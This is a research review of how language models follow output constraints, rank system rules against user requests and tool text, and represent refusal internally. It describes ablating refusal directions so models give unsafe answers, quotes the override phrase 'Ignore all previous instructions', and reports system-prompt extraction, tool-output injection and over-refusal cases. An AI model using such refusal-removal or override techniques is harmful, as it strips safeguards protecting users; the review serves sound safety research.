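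The Qwen model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has 60 small subnetworks and uses four of them for each token. For the same instruction, the base and fine-tuned chat versions used the subnetworks at very similar rates, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. The sets of active neurons differed more, with similarities of 0.44 to 0.59. Fine-tuning thus seems to have changed activity within the subnetworks more than the choice of subnetworks.

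### Instructions compared with examples

A model can learn what to do from an instruction ("give the capital of each country") or from examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago"). If both activate the same representation of the task, then many parts of the network that seem specific to following instructions are used to do the task however the user specifies it.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions with examples on about 50 simple tasks. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts the model had answered correctly. They put that average into prompts that gave no useful information about the task and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They then added up the averages of the 20 heads that increased this likelihood most to get a *function vector*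 for the task. In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when the prompt contained neither instructions nor examples.

The 20 attention heads that helped most with instructions were mostly different from the 20 that helped most with examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share far fewer, on average about 0.6 heads in the 3B model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B model, which has 1,024.

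A different way of choosing heads gives a much higher overlap in the same model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the output of each head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into the words it made most likely. For some heads, these words described the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

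These results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by the meaning of their output. Yang and colleagues also used a lenient criterion, under which a head qualified if at least one of its ten most likely words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. They then tested whether these heads affected performance by copying the heads' outputs into prompts with no information about the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but they recovered from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

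A shared head may carry different information for different tasks. One head in layer 16 produced words for cities when the task was to name a capital, and words for companies when the task was to name a product's maker. Copying the shared heads' outputs from a related task didn't have the same effect as copying them from the right one. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how much two tasks have in common, as counting deleted neurons did in the two-number example. Two output constraints could use the same head but different directions in its output.

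*Causal Head Gating* (2025) uses a more direct test for a double dissociation. It fits one mask that suppresses some attention heads so that a model can no longer do tasks from examples but can still do them from instructions, and a second mask that does the reverse. Each mask is fitted on five tasks and tested on a sixth. The results for forming plurals were as follows.

| Mask | Accuracy from examples | Accuracy from instructions |
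|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to keep examples | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to keep instructions | 0% | 21% |

Each masked model beats the other on one of the two measures, so the result meets Shallice's stricter test for a double dissociation. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also appeared on a task outside the five used for fitting. But the separation is far from complete. The mask meant to preserve instruction-following still lowered performance by 77 percentage points, so for this task, following instructions seems to need some of the heads that the model uses to learn from examples.

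### How much the components are shared

The evidence suggests that models carry out different output constraints through a similar sequence of stages and with some shared components, but it does not support the idea that a single set of components carries out every constraint. Most of this evidence comes from six constraints in models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The failure of general compliance probes is consistent with this conclusion.

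Restoring neurons from one constraint and testing another could miss a relay head that all six constraints need. Like the shared reading stage in the earlier example, such a head would be revealed only by damaging it. The middle-layer heads are the best candidates, since removing them had a much larger effect than restoring them. The limited overlap between the top-ranked heads is evidence against a single relay that dominates every constraint, but lower-ranked heads could still matter to all of them. Researchers could test this by removing the heads found for one constraint and measuring compliance with the other five.

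For simple tasks, the evidence for shared early processing is weaker because the instructions were so similar. The evidence that instructions and examples lead to partly shared representations is better, but it concerns how a model identifies a task, such as naming a capital, and not whether it keeps to a word limit while doing it.

None of these studies tests refusal or whether a system rule overrides a user's request. The masking method could be extended to both. Researchers could fit one mask to break JSON output while preserving appropriate refusals, fit another to do the reverse, and test each on constraints and requests not used in the fitting.

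## Obeying system rules when the user asks for something else

When an operator requires JSON and a customer asks for plain prose, an assistant may answer in prose either because it can't write valid JSON or because it puts the customer's request first. Tests such as IFEval measure how well a model carries out instructions, but not how it decides which one takes priority when they conflict. If both depended on one ability, models that are good at the first should also be good at the second.

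Whose instructions should take priority is a matter of policy. Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec left the order essentially unchanged, with OpenAI first, then the developer, then the user.

### Equal skill, unequal obedience

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on 100 writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as writing at least 10 sentences or fewer than five. They put one constraint in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, and also tested each pair the other way round. When the prompt contained only one constraint, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

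Skill at meeting the constraints doesn't explain why some models obey the system more often than others. GPT-4o mini followed single constraints 85% of the time and Llama 70B 87%, but when the system and user conflicted, GPT-4o mini followed the system 46% of the time and Llama 70B only 16%. Recognizing the conflict didn't ensure that a model obeyed the system, either. In one version of the test, Llama 70B pointed out the contradiction in 20% of its responses, and in those it still followed the user (38%) more often than the system (31%).

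*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger contrast across nine tasks, including formatting, translation, password protection and tool use. When all the instructions were merged into one user message and didn't conflict, Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3 and GPT-4o 91.9. When a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one, Llama's score fell to 14.0 and GPT-4o's to 70.0. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o's lead probably comes from OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

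How well a model follows the hierarchy can also vary from task to task. Qwen2 72B scored 99.5 when the system prompt set a classification task and the user asked for something else, but only 34.7 when the user tried to extract a system prompt that contained a password.

### System Authority Delta

The share of conflicts in which a model follows the system's instruction is hard to interpret by itself, because it also depends on habits that have nothing to do with who gave the instruction. When the choice is between English and French, a model that always writes English will follow the system half the time, because English is the system's constraint in half the prompts. A model that always follows the latest instruction will never follow the system.

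Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, designed a test that accounts for such habits. They wrote 41 pairs of opposed constraints on language, format, wording, style and content, all checkable by a program, and tested eight models under four conditions.

| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| System only | One constraint | Task |
| User only | Nothing | One constraint and the task |
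| Conflict | One constraint | The opposite constraint and the task |
| Same message | No constraint | Both constraints and the task |

They used 50 tasks and tested each constraint both as a system instruction and as a user instruction. In the conflict condition, they also tried every combination of five wordings for the system prompt and five for the user's message, which brought the total to 114,800 prompts per model.

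Every model followed system and user constraints at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. When the two conflicted, adherence to the system constraint ranged from 10% to 96% across models. Failure to carry out constraints could account for only a few percentage points of that range.

To isolate the effect of the system role, Balp-Straffon and colleagues defined the *System Authority Delta*:

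System Authority Delta is the share of conflicts in which a model follows the system's instruction, minus the share in which it follows the same instruction when both conflicting instructions are in the user's message.

For this comparison, they used the plainest wording and counted how often the model followed the first of the two instructions in the user's message. Suppose Model X and Model Y both follow the system instruction in 60% of conflicts. When both instructions are in the user's message, Model X follows the first one 30% of the time, so its delta is +0.30, and the system role has doubled the instruction's success rate. Model Y follows the first one 80% of the time, so its delta is −0.20, and its operator would do better to put the rule first in the user's message.

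The eight models fell into three groups.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Effect of the system role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | Helps the instruction |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.20 | Helps the instruction |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | Helps the instruction |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | Almost none |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | Hurts the instruction |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | Hurts the instruction |
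| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | Hurts the instruction |

The Gemma 3 result is a check on the measure. Gemma 3's chat template has no separate system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. The conflict and same-message prompts are therefore nearly identical, so the delta should be close to zero.

The negative values are more surprising. A preference for the latest instruction can't easily explain them, because the system's instruction comes first in both conditions. Perhaps these models treat the system prompt as background and the user's message as the actual request, but the experiment doesn't test this.

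The models also differed in how they responded to claims of authority. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while the three models with clearly positive deltas had no comparable drop. Stating in the system prompt that it was locked and had absolute priority raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

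These results separate ranking instructions from carrying them out, at least in behaviour. But this is a single dissociation, because every model carried out constraints well and only the ranking varied. The results also don't show that the two abilities use different components. A model that correctly puts the JSON rule first still has to write JSON, presumably with the same components it uses when the user doesn't ask for another format.

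### Reading the outcome before the answer

Llama 3.1 8B rarely obeys the system when the user asks for something else, possibly because it never represents the conflict internally. To test this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether it would follow the system or the user. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

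Much of this outcome is predictable without looking inside the model, because the model follows the system rule far more often in some conflicts than in others. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, which one came from the system, and how each was worded scored 0.80. The activations therefore seem to add 17 points.

Some of those 17 points may come from the model's fixed preferences. As described, the surface classifier adds one weight for the pair of constraints to another for which constraint goes to the system and which to the user. If a model always writes English rather than Spanish, and always writes normally rather than in capitals, then whether it obeys the system depends entirely on which constraint the system was given. If the favoured constraint is listed first in one pair and second in the other, no single assignment weight works for both pairs, and the classifier is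 at chance on them. A lookup table with an entry for each pair and assignment would be right every time. The activations contain the instructions themselves, so a probe could use these preferences without detecting any process that compares the system's instructions with the user's.

Probes on two other models also beat their surface classifiers, with 0.95 against 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.93 against 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B. But these best results came from the last token of the answer in Qwen and the first in GPT-OSS, when the answer may already reveal the outcome. For example, if the conflict is over whether to begin with "Hello" or "Greetings", the first word shows which instruction the model followed. Only the Llama figure is clearly a prediction made before the answer.

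Testing probes on categories of constraint they weren't trained on is more relevant to whether the mechanism is shared. The probes mostly failed this test, with an average accuracy across categories of 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in GPT-OSS, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within categories. Heo and colleagues found something similar for compliance without conflict, where probes failed on unfamiliar types of instruction. This test is weaker than theirs, though, because the probes weren't very accurate even within a category and a badly placed threshold can lower balanced accuracy.

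### What steering changed

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obey the system. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and an opening "Hello" or "Greetings". For each conflict, they trained a probe on the activations at layer 12 and took its direction from "user wins" towards "system wins". They also averaged the four directions. They calculated compliance only among responses that weren't broken, so that nonsense wouldn't count as compliance. At one setting, a direction from a probe trained on all the conflicts together had appeared to raise compliance to 28%, but 98% of the responses were repetition loops.

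| Direction added | Strength | System compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| One of the four | 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four | 7 | 0.530 |

The four conflicts may share a signal for "obey the system", which averaging strengthens. For example, if each direction has length one, with a shared part of 0.5 and a remainder unrelated to the others, averaging the four partly cancels the remainders. After the average is rescaled to length one, its shared part is 0.76, so steering at the same strength would push harder along the shared signal.

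But averaging could also help if the four directions had nothing in common. The researchers tested every direction on all four conflicts, so a direction that worked only on its own conflict would look weak overall. If it raised compliance there to 60% and left the other three at 13%, the overall rate would be 25%, near the top of the range they found for single directions. The average of four unrelated directions contains half of each, so it would push the model at half strength on every conflict. If that were enough to raise compliance on each to 40%, the overall rate would also be 40%, close to the observed 39.5%. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by applying the average to the benchmark's 37 conflicts that didn't contribute to it.

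The pattern of successes is some evidence for a signal tied to the system role. In the list and greeting conflicts, steering at strength 7 made the model more likely to follow the system's constraint, whichever of the two it was, so steering wasn't simply promoting one kind of list or one greeting.

In the JSON conflict, however, it worked in only one arrangement. Compliance reached 85% when the system asked for plain English and the user wanted JSON. It stayed very low when the system required JSON and the user wanted plain English, as happens with the internet provider's assistant. A direction that favoured plain English regardless of who asked for it would produce this result. The tense conflict was also one-sided, and the program that checked the answers counted any that avoided the past tense as present tense, so some passed by switching to the future.

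Steering also showed that the direction that best predicts the outcome isn't necessarily the one that changes it. The direction that separated the two outcomes most cleanly at layer 12 raised compliance only to 0.156. On the larger dataset, three standard methods found three almost unrelated directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A network can therefore have many directions that predict which instruction it follows, and most may have little effect on that outcome.

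All the steering evidence comes from one model and four conflicts between system and user instructions about the form of the response. It doesn't show whether steering along the same directions would affect how well the model obeys a system rule against giving legal advice.

### System rules and social authority

The system role is only one way to give an instruction authority. A user's message can also attribute one request to a chief executive and a conflicting one to an intern. If models had a general mechanism for ranking instructions by the authority of their source, it might handle both kinds of conflict.

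In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between social authorities in Llama 3.1 8B, using 120,000 prompts based on Geng and colleagues' benchmark. For the first kind, the system and user messages gave conflicting constraints. For the second, the user's message contained both constraints and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. For each kind of conflict, Zeng trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether the answer would follow the higher authority, the lower one or neither. All the probes worked well, with an AUROC above 0.89.

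The directions for the three social conflicts were similar, but the direction for system-user conflicts was roughly perpendicular to them. This suggests that the network represents the outcome of system-user conflicts separately.

Low similarity between probe directions is limited evidence, though, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found very different directions for a single kind of outcome. Zeng's result is more convincing because the directions for the social conflicts did resemble each other, which shows that the method could detect similarity. But those conflicts also all put both constraints in the user's message, so the probes may separate prompts by where the instructions are rather than by the kind of authority behind them.

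Zeng also estimated how much each constraint's words, as read by the attention heads, directly raised or lowered the score of the answer's first token. The two constraints pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system-user conflicts and 16% of majority-minority conflicts. In those cases, the system's constraint favoured the chosen token only 11% of the time, and the majority's constraint 72% of the time. Llama thus seems to detect many conflicts between system and user without resolving them in the system's favour. The calculation covers only one token and direct effects, so it could miss a decision formed across several layers.

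Zeng tried to make the model defer to the system as it defers to a majority, by adding a steering vector. The vector was the average activation in majority-minority conflicts minus the average in system-user conflicts. Zeng reports that adding it strengthened instruction-following in general, whoever gave the instruction, and not obedience to the system in particular. If so, the model would have a general tendency to comply that is separate from how it ranks speakers.

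The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from case studies of a single question, about the capital of China. The system rule and the user's request set conflicting lengths, one under five words and the other over 30. Steering shortened the answer whether the short limit came from the system or the user. A vector that only shortens answers would have the same effect, and it would make the model worse at following the request for more than 30 words. In one of the two arrangements, random vectors also shortened the answers at high strengths.

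### Rules under pressure from users and from tools

Newer models follow system rules over conflicting user requests much more often than the models Geng and colleagues tested, although the tests aren't directly comparable. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, a user challenged a system rule. In others, a tool returned a web page, email or file containing an instruction that conflicted with the user's task. On average, the models followed the system rule over the user's challenge in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over the tool's text in 69.6%. Without a conflict, they succeeded more than 96% of the time in both settings.

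Across models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.83. This is consistent with a common ability to respect the hierarchy, but McCauley and colleagues didn't control for general capability, which alone could raise both scores. They conclude that robustness to such conflicts isn't "a single uniform capability", and comparisons between some pairs of models support this conclusion. The table shows how often each of two models upheld different requirements. In every row except the first, the conflicting instruction came from a tool.

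| Requirement | Grok 4.20 | GLM 5 |
|---|---|---|
| System rules against the user (all types) | 92.7% | 86.3% |
| Form of the answer | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| Accurate and complete content | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| Not disclosing information | 46.7% | 90.8% |
| Taking only permitted actions | 46.2% | 91.8% |

Grok did better on form and content, and GLM did far better on disclosure and actions. Scores varied by only a few points between runs, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. A single ability doesn't explain it either, even if some requirements are harder than others. But the developers may have trained their models against different attacks. The result also doesn't show which components either model uses, because it compares two separately trained models rather than two altered copies of one network.

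Models obeyed even similar rules at different rates. They followed a system rule against using a particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a rule against using any tool only 53.2% of the time.

Two models can also have similar scores for different reasons. With no warning about tool output, Grok 4.20 kept to the user's task in 31.0% of cases and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in 31.6%. With a detailed warning in the system prompt, Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. Grok evidently could ignore instructions in tool output once told not to trust them, while Nova either didn't take in the warning or couldn't apply it.

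### Finding the rule, ranking it and acting on it

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used models' written reasoning to locate these failures more precisely. They divided obedience into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict between them, and producing an answer that fits the resolution. They used a language model to judge at which stage each failed response first went wrong. The written reasoning may not reflect everything the network computes, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence rather than a complete record.

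One study adapted IHEval's conflicts by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's rule and the user's contradictory request. The main cause of failure depended on the model, the task and the distance between the two instructions. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together, but as more text separated them, it increasingly failed to recall the system's rule at all. On safety rules, it usually recalled the rule but still ranked it wrongly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety rules, its reasoning had usually reached the right decision, but its response didn't follow it.

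In one failure of this last kind, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the secret code, but then included it in the pseudocode.

In a separate experiment, Gemma 4 31B could recognise a conflict between instructions and was able to follow the higher-ranking one, but often didn't. The system prompt told it to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one exchange between the system prompt and this request, and never when there were eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether its answer had broken one, it was right nearly every time.

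Models regained much of this lost obedience when asked to check their own drafts and rewrite any that broke a higher-ranking instruction. This cut failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Checking the user's message for a conflict beforehand also helped, but less reliably against an attacker who kept revising the request. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, this check had detected the conflict and triggered a warning to the model, but the model broke the rule anyway.

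## Refusal inside the network: one direction or several

Refusal allows a more direct test of shared components than most kinds of compliance, because researchers can largely switch it off inside a network and see what else changes. If refusing a request depended on the same components as writing JSON, switching off refusal should also make the model write worse JSON. The value of this test depends on what the intervention removes, and researchers' accounts of that have changed since 2024.

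### The single-direction claim

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They defined the refusal direction as a *difference in means*:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

Stolfo and colleagues used a similar subtraction for output constraints, but compared the same requests with and without an instruction. Here the two sets contain different requests, so any average difference between them becomes part of the direction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

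Ablating the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient, and this made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

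More than one direction can pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. For example, if a refusal signal goes through two stages in turn, blocking either stage prevents refusal and activating either one causes it.

Removing the direction hardly affected general ability. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on MMLU (knowledge), ARC (science) and GSM8K (mathematics) rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Two of the factor studies linked TruthfulQA to instruction-following, so the drop could reflect a shared mechanism. It could also reflect the benchmark's content, since its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. None of these benchmarks measures how well models follow output constraints.

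### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that caused refusal when added and, when ablated, prevented refusal without changing answers to harmless requests.

Researchers found *cones* of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in which none has a negative weight, because pushing backwards along one would weaken refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures had weak effects in higher-dimensional cones, especially in small models.

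Finding five dimensions doesn't show that there are five mechanisms, because ablating one direction can change the signal along a perpendicular one in later layers. In the earlier two-number example, ablating the JSON direction left the perpendicular legal-advice signal unchanged, but only at that point in the network. Suppose the activations are (3, 2) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 5). If an ablation sets the first number to zero before that layer, the result is (0, 2), so the second number is 2 instead of 5.

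Wollschläger and colleagues found that, in real models, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which requires that ablating either direction leaves the other as prominent in the activations at every layer as it was before.

Several refusal directions met this criterion closely, and ablating any of them reduced refusal more than ablating random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that their contributions to refusal are partly separate. However, the search optimised all of them towards the same target answers and checked independence only at the last token of the prompt. An optimised direction may also change a model's behaviour even if it contributes little to the model's ordinary refusals.

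Perpendicular directions, like those Zeng found for system-user and social conflicts, therefore can't prove that the underlying mechanisms are independent. The same would be true of a JSON direction perpendicular to a refusal direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Harm is only one reason to decline a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat.

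| Reason for declining | Categories |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General safety (from two datasets), crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Limits of the model | Unsupported tasks, requests that treat the model as human |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
| Resemblance to harmful requests | Prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal |

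They computed each category's direction by subtracting the average activation on 32 ordinary prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Crime and hate speech were much closer (0.92), while general safety and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular (0.13). Professional advice, which would cover the internet provider's rule against legal advice, had a similarity of 0.80 with crime and 0.67 with indeterminate requests.

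Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.96. Subject matter probably doesn't either, since all 11 categories covered many subjects, including politics and law.

The typical similarity of about 0.5 is harder to interpret, because ten of the 11 categories drew their ordinary prompts from the same pool. Suppose the averages for two categories are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the average for ordinary prompts is (0, 0, 1). Each pair of these vectors has a cosine similarity of 0. Subtracting the third from each of the others gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value near 0.5 could therefore come entirely from the shared pool of ordinary prompts. The very high and very low values are better evidence that some kinds of refusal are closer to each other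 than to the rest.

### How different directions can have the same effect

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma decline at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on them. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act on a single control for refusal.

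An example with three numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose refusal depends only on the first number, and the other two affect the reason the model gives for refusing. The direction for harmful requests is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, but adding either one raises the first number by 1, so both have the same effect on refusal.

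Ablation gives a different result. Removing the harmful-request direction from the activations (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0), and the model no longer refuses. Removing the same direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the refusal signal remains, which might be enough for the model to decline an incomplete request.

The ablation results in Gemma resemble this example. Gemma initially declined every test prompt. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, it declined 0% to 15% of prompts in the safety, content-policy and XSTest categories, and 34% to 45% in the other four. The safety direction therefore contributes to many non-safety refusals but doesn't fully account for them. Llama and Qwen also still declined 11% to 49% of the non-safety prompts after ablation, but the test used prompts that Gemma had declined, so it doesn't show how much their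 own refusal rates fell.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with the direction. In one sample reply, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests said it couldn't understand the user and asked for more context. Gemma always cited its limits as an AI when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, and usually cited safety when steered along the direction for crime. In the other two models, the reasons matched the directions less closely.

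The claim that refusal has a single control is less certain than the steering results suggest. When steering makes a model refuse nearly everything, all the directions look alike. At a lower steering strength, the directions produced similar rates of appropriate refusal but different rates of over-refusal. Gemma declined 91% to 99% of the prompts it should decline with every direction, but it also declined 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the four non-safety directions and 56% to 82% with the others.

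Ablation results also depend heavily on how researchers construct the direction. Removing the direction for any one category eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals in a test that pooled all the categories. According to the paper's main results, removing a direction built from all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, which would be good evidence for a large shared component. However, the appendix lists averages of only 35% to 46% for directions built that way, and the 70% to 87% figures match those for other kinds of direction.

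### Refusing by mistake

A model could over-refuse because its ordinary refusal signal is too strong, or because something else makes it decline harmless requests. The XSTest direction can't show which, because it came from the unsafe prompts in that test. Joad and colleagues separately took Gemma's average activation on harmless prompts it had refused and subtracted its average on harmless prompts it had answered. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, with a similarity of about 0.10.

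Both sets of prompts in that comparison were harmless, so the difference between them can't reflect actual harm. The low similarity suggests that much of the usual refusal direction represents the harmfulness of a request rather than the model's refusal.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found more overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied over-refusal on legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The average over-refusal direction had a similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, but the over-refusal direction varied from task to task. Ablating the harmful-request direction reduced appropriate refusals more than mistaken ones. Over-refusal thus seems to share part of the ordinary refusal signal but also to depend on the task.

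### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to look for the parts that different refusals share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of vectors from a long list. It is called "sparse" because only a few of the vectors are used at once. Each vector, together with how strongly it is present, is a *feature*. In the two-number example, the activations (8, 2) were the sum of an ordinary request (1, 1), a JSON signal (3, 4) and a legal-advice signal (4, −3). A sparse autoencoder has to learn such vectors from the activations alone, and then identify which ones are present in each case.

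For each category of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on prompts the model had correctly refused than on harmless prompts it had answered. They averaged the vectors of the top ten to get a new direction, and steering Gemma along it increased both refusal and over-refusal. Random features had much weaker effects. The researchers describe a core of features common to every category and a tail of features specific to one or a few, such as those for legal disclaimers or short replies like "I don't understand".

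The size of the core is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. According to its appendix, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features in Gemma appeared in all 11 categories, depending on the layer. But the appendix also lists pairs of categories with only 731 to 787 features in common, and the number shared by all 11 can't exceed the number shared by any two.

Even the lower figures may overstate the overlap. The autoencoders had 16,384 features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. A list of the top 1,000 could include many features that were never active on either set of prompts and so tied at zero. If the ranking always breaks ties in the same order, those features would appear on every list even if they were unrelated to refusal. The overlap among the top ten would be more informative, because those features changed the model's behaviour.

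A shared feature may also have more than one role. GPT-4 labelled each feature using the prompts that activated it most. It labelled one feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" using prompts from the combined data, but "Malware and doxxing requests" using prompts about crime. The labels might differ only because the prompts did. Still, a feature can appear in two categories without carrying the same information in both, as with the attention head that produced words for both cities and companies.

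### Models that reason before answering

When a chat model without written reasoning refuses, it usually does so from its first words, but a reasoning model can decide later. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each prompt and several answers for each piece, then scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1.

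Answers varied much less when the reasoning was fixed. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the average standard deviation per prompt fell from 0.21 to 0.11, and in GPT-OSS it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. The prompt alone therefore doesn't always determine whether these models refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed one refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the written reasoning. The two generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that the models represent refusal differently at the two stages. Ordinary differences between a prompt and a stretch of reasoning could also lower the similarity. Ablating either direction reduced refusals in all four models, though less reliably than in chat models without reasoning.

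The direction from the written reasoning also hurt performance more. On tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and hard reasoning puzzles, scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

One explanation is that these models use some of the same processes to reason about harmful requests and mathematical problems. The other is that the direction includes information unrelated to refusal. This is plausible because the direction came from averages over entire pieces of reasoning. Reasoning that ends in compliance often contains plans for carrying out the task, while reasoning that ends in refusal may not, so the difference between the averages could include some of what a model needs to plan a solution.

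Interventions that reduce refusal in chat models can also lower their TruthfulQA scores. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their optimised directions with difference-in-means directions in seven models. The optimised directions reduced refusal about as well, but the average loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction and to 56.7 with the optimised one. At least part of the original loss therefore came from the method used to find the direction rather than from the loss of refusal. The same comparison in reasoning models would help to separate these two explanations there.

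### What happens to format compliance

No published study seems to have measured IFEval scores after ablating a refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, by testing a very simple output constraint, which is to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity when the questions were open-ended, but almost never when the models had to choose a letter.

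Removing the refusal direction left the probabilities of the letters essentially unchanged. This suggests that the models don't need the direction to answer with a letter, but the direction was also only weakly present before it was removed. In Llama, the multiple-choice questions aligned with it only about a third as strongly as the open-ended versions did, and hardly more than harmless prompts did. Choosing a letter is also much easier than keeping to a word limit or returning valid JSON.

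Epifantsev and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. Removing the selected heads had a weaker effect in Qwen3.

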